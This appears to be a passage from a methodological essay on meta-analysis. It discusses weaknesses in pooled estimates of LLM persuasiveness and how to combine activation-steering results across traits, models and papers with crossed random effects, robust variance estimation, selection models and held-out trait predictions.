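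The individual coefficients depend on very few comparisons. All five GPT-3 results come from single messages and all three Claude results come from conversations, so only GPT-4 appears in both formats. One GPT-4 paper tested conversations about politics, with a fitted effect of 0.22, and another tested single messages about health, with a fitted effect of −0.05. The regression splits this gap of 0.27 into an estimated decrease of 0.49 for using a single message and an estimated increase of 0.22 for health compared with politics. The only papers that cover both subjects with the same model family and format are two on GPT-3.

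Personalisation, which the statistical model did not include, may also explain part of the apparent advantage of conversation. One of the two comparisons in the paper on GPT-4 conversations used personalised arguments, and Hölbling and colleagues note that its effect was notably high, probably for that reason.

Comparisons between language models are no more secure. GPT-3 was less persuasive than GPT-4 by 0.06 when the analysis considered only which model was used, but more persuasive by 0.22 in a combined analysis of the same data. The combined analysis attributed much of GPT-3's weak performance to the single-message format, although no study had tested GPT-3 in conversation.

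A large R² can also leave much unexplained. An I² of 76% means that τ² was about 3.2 times the typical sampling variance. An R² of 82% reduces τ² to about 0.57 times the sampling variance, which gives a residual I² of 0.57 / 1.57, or 36%, as the review reports. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), had eight studies, 12 effects and an R² of 84%, but a residual I² of only 14%. R² barely changed between the versions, while the share of the remaining variation that reflected real differences more than doubled.

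New data would test the combined model better than either figure does. The model predicts that GPT-4 will beat human persuaders by 0.44 standard deviations in conversations about health, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.67. None of the seven papers tested that combination.

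## Applying meta-analysis to intervention studies

Steering papers often share models, datasets and traits, whereas medical trials rarely share patients. According to Wehner and colleagues, eight of the ten most used models in steering papers belong to the Llama family or derive from it. A single paper may also report hundreds of effects.

A reviewer who searched by title could count the 50 traits in Bas and Novak's paper twice, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) is another version of it, with the same averages for relevance and coherence.

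### Putting results on one scale

For results that count replies, a suitable effect size is the log odds ratio:

log odds ratio = ln(odds of the trait with steering / odds without it)

The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a and b are the numbers of steered replies with and without the trait, and c and d are the counts for unsteered replies. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, steering raised the number of replies with clarifying questions from 20 to 43 out of 50. The odds rose from 20/30 to 43/7, so the log odds ratio is 2.2, with a standard error of 0.5. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the formula treats the two sets of replies as independent, but both sets answered the same prompts.

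Deeks and colleagues describe a conversion that allows counts to be combined with judge scores. It multiplies the log odds ratio and its standard error by √3/π, or about 0.55, which gives a standardised difference of 1.2 for clarifying questions. The conversion assumes that each yes-or-no result reflects an underlying score with a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution and the same spread with and without steering.

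The log odds ratio can't be calculated when a trait never appears, because its formula then takes the logarithm of zero. Most software avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count. If steering lowers a trait from 40% to 0%, the corrected log odds ratio is −4.2 with 50 replies per condition and −6.5 with 500, although the observed rates are the same. A logistic regression on the original counts avoids the correction.

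Dividing a difference in judge scores by the standard deviation gives comparable effect sizes only if the standard deviation measures the same variation in every study. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 between prompts and 20 between replies to the same prompt, and that steering raises the average score by 20 points. A team that scores one reply per prompt finds a standard deviation of 22.4 and an effect size of 0.9. A team that averages the scores of 20 replies per prompt before calculating the standard deviation finds 11.0 and an effect size of 1.8. A narrow set of prompts would also inflate the effect size by reducing the standard deviation.

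Studies that standardise by the spread of the changes, rather than the spread of the scores, add another inconsistency. It is safer to analyse judge scores in points out of 100 and standardise them only when combining them with counts, using the spread of scores for single replies to a common set of prompts.

Ong and colleagues treat judge scores as rankings because a step from 1 to 2 may not equal a step from 3 to 4. In their study, two judge models agreed closely (a correlation of 0.93), but a human rater's agreement with the main judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across 15 behaviours and reached the target of 0.70 for only four. If a judge scores a trait unreliably, the noise can hide a real change and make the trait look hard to steer.

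Scores near the ends of the scale are also skewed. As a rough check, Deeks and colleagues divide the distance from the average to the nearer end of the scale by the standard deviation. A result below 1 is strong evidence of skew. On a scale that starts at 0, a rare trait with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.5, so the average and standard deviation describe its scores poorly.

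Using log odds reduces ceiling effects in count data, but estimates of effects near the limit are very imprecise. If 49 of 50 steered replies show a trait, the standard error of the log odds ratio is at least 1.0, no matter how many unsteered replies there are.

Slopes per unit of steering strength are not comparable between models. Ong and colleagues compared effects only within a model, because the largest usable strengths were between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma 3 4B and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

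### The best of many strengths

Many papers try several strengths and report the best result. This favours strengths that were lucky as well as strengths that work. If the true success rate is 50% at every strength and each test uses fresh replies, the best observed rate will exceed 50% by this many percentage points on average:

| Strengths tried | 50 replies each | 1,000 replies each |
|---|---|---|
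| 2 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 15.9 | 3.6 |

The bias is smaller when one strength is clearly best or when the results at different strengths rise and fall together. It is larger when researchers choose the best strength separately for each prompt. Fan and colleagues use this kind of search as an upper limit, counting a prompt as a success if any strength works. They tried 18 strengths for one kind of vector and 45 for the other. If every strength had an independent 5% chance of working on a prompt, 60% of prompts would succeed with 18 strengths and 90% with 45.

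A wide search finds intervention strengths that really are better as well as ones that score well by chance, so adding the size of the search to a meta-regression can't separate the two effects. Testing the chosen strength on new prompts, as Wu and colleagues did for AXBENCH, can separate them. An analyst should prefer results tested this way and mark the rest as possibly inflated.

### A model with crossed effects

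An ordinary random-effects model has one term for how far each study's effect lies from the average. Here the same trait appears in several models and papers, and each paper covers several traits, so the model needs separate terms that cross:

effect = b₀ + b × trait properties + c × study properties + T + M + P + TM + TP + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | The expected effect when every property is at its reference value |
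| b × trait properties | Differences that the coded properties of traits explain, such as dependence on facts |
| c × study properties | Differences that the coded properties of studies explain, such as answer format |
| T | How much easier or harder a trait is than its properties predict, in every model and paper |
| M | How much more or less a model responds than predicted, for every trait |
| P | A paper's general tendency to report high or low effects, for example because of a lenient judge |
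| TM | A trait's unusual response in one model |
| TP | The way one paper set up one trait, including its example texts, questions and scoring rubric |
| e | Sampling error |

Each term from T to TP has its own variance, and comparing these variances shows where the differences come from. If the variance of T is large and that of TP is small, the traits themselves differ. If the variance of TP is larger, much of what looks like a difference between traits comes from how each team tested them.

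An analysis can separate these terms only if the papers overlap in the traits and models they test. *DEPART* (2026), which fits a similar statistical model to language models' scores on multilingual benchmarks, leaves out the term for each combination of model, benchmark and language. With one score per combination, that term would be indistinguishable from noise. A steering analysis could estimate the equivalent term if papers released the models' replies or reported standard errors.

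Random effects suit traits because the aim is to predict results for untested traits. For models, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the reliability of language models as raters, recommends random effects for conclusions about capable models in general and fixed effects for conclusions about a specific set. With only three models, the estimate of the variance between models is so uncertain that it is wiser to limit conclusions to those three.

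If papers release individual replies, the analyst can compare the steered and unsteered replies to each prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this pairing because it removes differences in difficulty between prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 and paired scores correlate at 0.6, pairing reduces the standard error of the mean difference over 50 prompts from 4.0 points to 2.5.

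However, measuring each trait more precisely soon stops helping, because the number of distinct traits limits how much can be learned about traits in general. For example, a study might compare ten dispositions with ten knowledge-dependent traits, where the true log odds ratios within each group have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 replies per condition and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.48. Collecting a hundred times as many replies lowers it only to 0.45, while testing 40 traits per group with the original 50 replies lowers it to 0.24.

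### Six results from one set of traits

The experiment by Fan and colleagues shows how easily dependence can mislead. They tested two kinds of vector in three models, and high-level traits succeeded about twice as often as low-level traits in all six combinations:

| Model | Ratio, mean-difference vectors | Ratio, classifier vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 | 1.8 |
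| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The six results share the same 150 traits, 50 prompts and judge, so a quirk in the list of traits would affect all of them. Their agreement in direction is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time. If the errors in the six results had a correlation of 0.8, together they would carry as much information as 1.2 independent results. The six results are good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one small model or one kind of vector, but weak evidence that it would hold for another list of traits.

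At least 11 of the 50 low-level traits are such quirks, requiring an exact number of sentences or bullet points, or a fixed phrase such as "in other words". No high-level trait requires any of these. Even if all 11 had failed every time, the other low-level traits would have succeeded on about 13% of attempts with mean-difference vectors in Qwen, compared with 23% for high-level traits. Those 11 traits therefore can't explain the whole gap, though other differences in exactness might.

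The division of traits into levels is also debatable. Using markdown headings counts as a low-level trait and organising a reply with clear sections and subheadings counts as a high-level one, although the two behaviours overlap.

### A coding sheet

Testing moderators requires the same information about every trait and study. Wehner and colleagues recorded each paper's method, layers, data, models and successful and unsuccessful concepts, but not the size of each effect or the properties of each trait. A sheet for the present question could look like this:

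| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Disposition or knowledge | Whether a good reply needs no, some or many facts about a particular subject |
| Abstraction | From 1 (the form of the text) to 5 (an overall role or outlook) |
| Exactness | From 1 (a general tendency) to 5 (a fixed phrase or number) |
| Locality | Whether a word, a sentence or only a whole passage can show the trait |
| Baseline rate | How often the unsteered model shows the trait |
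| Earlier training | For the trait, against it, neither or unknown |
| Directional agreement | The average cosine between the example pairs and the steering vector |
| Model | Family, size, and base or instruction-tuned |
| Method | The intervention, how researchers built it, and the layers and tokens it affects |
| Search budget | The number of settings tried, and whether the final test used new prompts |
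| Answer format | Multiple choice, probabilities or free text |
| Quality threshold | The minimum fluency and relevance, and how failures count |

Baseline rate and earlier training depend on both the trait and the model, since one developer may train against a behaviour that another ignores. They could therefore explain some of the TM term, which abstraction alone can't. Directional agreement needs to be measured again with a single prompt format, because Braun and colleagues found that adding the same instructions to every pair raises agreement without improving steering.

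At least two people should code abstraction, exactness and locality from the trait's definition and example texts, without seeing any results. The measure of their agreement should correct for chance. If each coder classifies 70% of traits as dispositions, they will agree on 58% by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.52. If agreement is poor, the definitions need rewriting before anyone looks at the results.

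Coders may still know the results after these are removed from the material they code. To check, researchers can ask them afterwards to guess which traits responded well. If coders familiar with steering guess better than chance, a second group from outside the field can code the same traits. If the two groups' codes differ in a way that follows the published results, that would suggest bias. Good guesses alone wouldn't prove bias, because coders could also make them using a sensible theory.

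A language model may not work well as a blind coder because its training data may include the papers. Wehner and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help extract information, but found it too unreliable and read every paper themselves.

### Errors shared within a paper

The crossed model may still describe the dependence between results wrongly. Robust variance estimation guards against this. As Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, explain, it allows all the related effects into one meta-regression even when nobody knows exactly how they are related. The analyst starts with a working model of the dependence, then calculates standard errors from how far each paper's results miss the predictions as a group. For a simple average, the formula is

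standard error² = sum over papers of (sum of the paper's misses)² / (number of effects)²

Suppose a meta-analysis includes four papers with ten effects each. In two papers every effect is 0.3 above the average, and in the other two every effect is 0.3 below it. Treating the 40 effects as independent gives a standard error of 0.05. The robust formula gives 0.15 because it sums the deviations from the average within each paper before squaring them.

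Four papers would be too few to rely on this result. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) addresses the false positives that such tests can produce with few studies. Grouping by paper also does not account for the link between two papers that test the same trait, so the analyst should check whether the conclusion changes when results are grouped by trait.

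Averaging results within each paper can hide a moderator, as in the earlier example of studies with equal mixes of traits. This aggregation bias can also reverse a relationship. Suppose one paper tests traits with directional agreement of 0.2 and 0.4 and finds effects of 0.8 and 1.2. A second paper uses a prompt format that raises agreement to 0.7 and 0.9, and finds effects of 0.4 and 0.8. Higher agreement goes with a larger effect within each paper, but with a smaller effect when the papers' averages are compared. A single line fitted to all four results also slopes downwards.

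The remedy is to give the two relationships separate coefficients:

effect = b₀ + b(within) × (agreement − paper's average) + b(between) × paper's average

The within-paper coefficient is more relevant to traits because all the traits in a paper share the same format. Estimating it requires separate results for each trait, so a paper that reports only an average over 500 topics can't contribute.

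### Results that nobody published

A selection model estimates how the chance of publication depends on a result and gives more weight to the kinds of result that are published less often. In the earlier example of a hundred small studies with a true effect of 10 points, journals published all 30 significant results and 7 of the 70 others, and the published results average about 16 points. If the analyst knew that journals published only one in ten non-significant results, they could give each of those 7 results a weight of ten, which would bring the average back to about 10.

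In practice, the analyst has to estimate the publication rate from the published results, by assuming a shape for the distribution of true effects and checking whether there are fewer non-significant results than that distribution would produce. This method needs many studies, and its standard versions assume that the studies' results are independent.

These models fit steering research badly. With thousands of replies, almost any change is significant, so researchers are more likely to leave out a trait because its effect was small or because prompting did better than because the result was not significant. A common alternative is to check whether less precise studies report larger effects, but this can give a false positive here, because a success rate near 100% produces both a large log odds ratio and a large standard error.

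Selection models are therefore more useful for testing how fragile a conclusion is than for correcting it. The analyst can assume that authors publish all, half or a tenth of their weak results and check whether the difference between kinds of trait remains. The assumed rate should also vary by kind of trait, because missing results distort the comparison most when authors leave out failures more often for some kinds than for others. A simpler check is to separately analyse the papers that fixed a list of traits in advance and reported all of them.

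### Predicting traits left out of the analysis

Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results. For this analysis, the plan would fix the search, the main effect size, the coding sheet and a short list of moderators. Deeks and colleagues concede that reviewers usually know some results already when they write one. The most convincing version would therefore fit the model to existing papers and register its predictions for untested traits.

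Seven papers (Tan et al.; Bas and Novak; Zeng et al.; Fan et al.; Xu et al.; Ong et al.; Robertson et al.) tested a total of 452 traits, counting duplicates. That is plenty for the seven trait items on the sheet, by the rule of ten observations per moderator. But seven papers are too few to test even one property that varies only between papers. We can therefore learn more from the existing literature about traits than about the effects of different laboratories' habits.

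The decisive test is to remove every result for a trait, refit the regression and predict the trait's effect from its coded properties. The predictions should be closer to the removed results than the average effect for the same language model and intervention method is, and about 95% of the removed results should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. A high R² in the original data can't replace this test.

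In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did a closely parallel analysis of languages instead of traits. They gave open models the same grade-school mathematics problems in 15 languages and fitted a crossed logistic model to the results. Adding properties such as the amount of web text in a language and its grammatical distance from English as predictors reduced the variance between languages by 92%, but reduced the variance specific to each combination of model and language by only 23%.

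They then left out each language in turn. The predictive model estimated average accuracy in the omitted language to within 3.2 percentage points and a particular language model's accuracy in it to within 6.0 points. These errors were 63% and 39% smaller than those of a simple average. Using results from ten problem templates in the omitted language cut the error for a particular language model to 4.2 points. Some predictions were still far off. Apertus 70B was predicted to score 75% in English but scored 23%.

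If traits behave like languages, a coding sheet could identify traits that are generally difficult, but each model would still need a short pilot. Traits may be harder to predict because their properties are vaguer than a count of web pages. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between the wording of two behaviours' rubrics barely predicted a new vector's side effects, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. Predicting the same side effects as those of the behaviour with the most similar vector gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.52. Measurements inside the model may therefore predict more than descriptions do, although the study tested predictions of side effects, not of whether an intervention succeeds.

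Similar traits have to be held out together when testing a meta-analysis's predictions. Fan and colleagues' list includes teacher and tutor personas, and a meta-analytic model fitted to results for one could predict results for the other without any useful theory. Holding out a whole paper is a harder test because it also checks whether predictions hold with a new judge and new prompts. Even accurate predictions would not separate the effects of confounded properties.

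### Pooling or one common experiment

One objection to meta-analysis is that a single large experiment could avoid these corrections by testing hundreds of traits with the same models, prompts, search and judge. It would have no publication bias or missing standard errors, and its scores would not need converting. It could also separate properties that usually occur together, by including narrow dispositions and broad bodies of knowledge.

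Such an experiment is feasible. Fan and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 15 graphics processors for each combination of model and method. At that rate, testing their 150 traits with two methods in 20 small models would take about 900 processor-days, or nine days on 100 processors. Larger models would take more processor time.

The objection is largely right for comparing traits. But results from a common experiment also share its mistakes, as the six combinations in Fan and colleagues' data do. If the rubric for sycophancy is too strict, sycophancy will look hard to steer in all 20 models. Results from separate teams can reveal such a mistake because each team writes its own examples and rubrics.

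A better experiment would build that variation in by having several teams write separate examples, questions and rubrics for each trait. The tutorial on language models as raters gives a suitable measure of how reliably the results would rank the traits:

reliability = variance between traits / (variance between traits + error variance)

Suppose the variance between traits is 1.0 and the variance between versions of the same trait is 0.5. With one version of each trait, reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many replies the experiment collects. With three versions, the error variance falls to 0.17 and the limit rises to 0.86.

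Pooling is still worth doing first because the data already exist. It can show which moderators are worth including in the experiment and roughly how much results vary between teams, which determines how many versions of each trait to write. Researchers can then fit the crossed model to the old and new results together, with the experiment providing most of the evidence about traits.
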